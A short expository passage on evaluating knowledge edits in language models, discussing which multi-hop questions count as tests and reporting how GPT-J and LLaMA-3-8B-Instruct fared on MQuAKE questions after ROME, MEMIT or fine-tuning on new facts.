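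Plain two-hop questions about the Tower's country or river also qualify if the researchers have tested the unedited model on the equivalent questions. Questions that describe the Tower instead of naming it, such as "Which city has the best-known tower built by Eiffel's company?", qualify too, though a bias toward the new answer can inflate the scores on these.

Edits that record real changes mostly avoid the problem of undetermined consequences, because the consequences are already facts. Once Rishi Sunak became British prime minister, there was no doubt who the prime minister's spouse was. After ROME or MEMIT edits, GPT-J answered almost none of MQuAKE's questions of this kind correctly. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct also did badly on them after ROME, but it answered most of them correctly after Yao and colleagues trained it on plain statements of the new facts, so that model could make the inferences.
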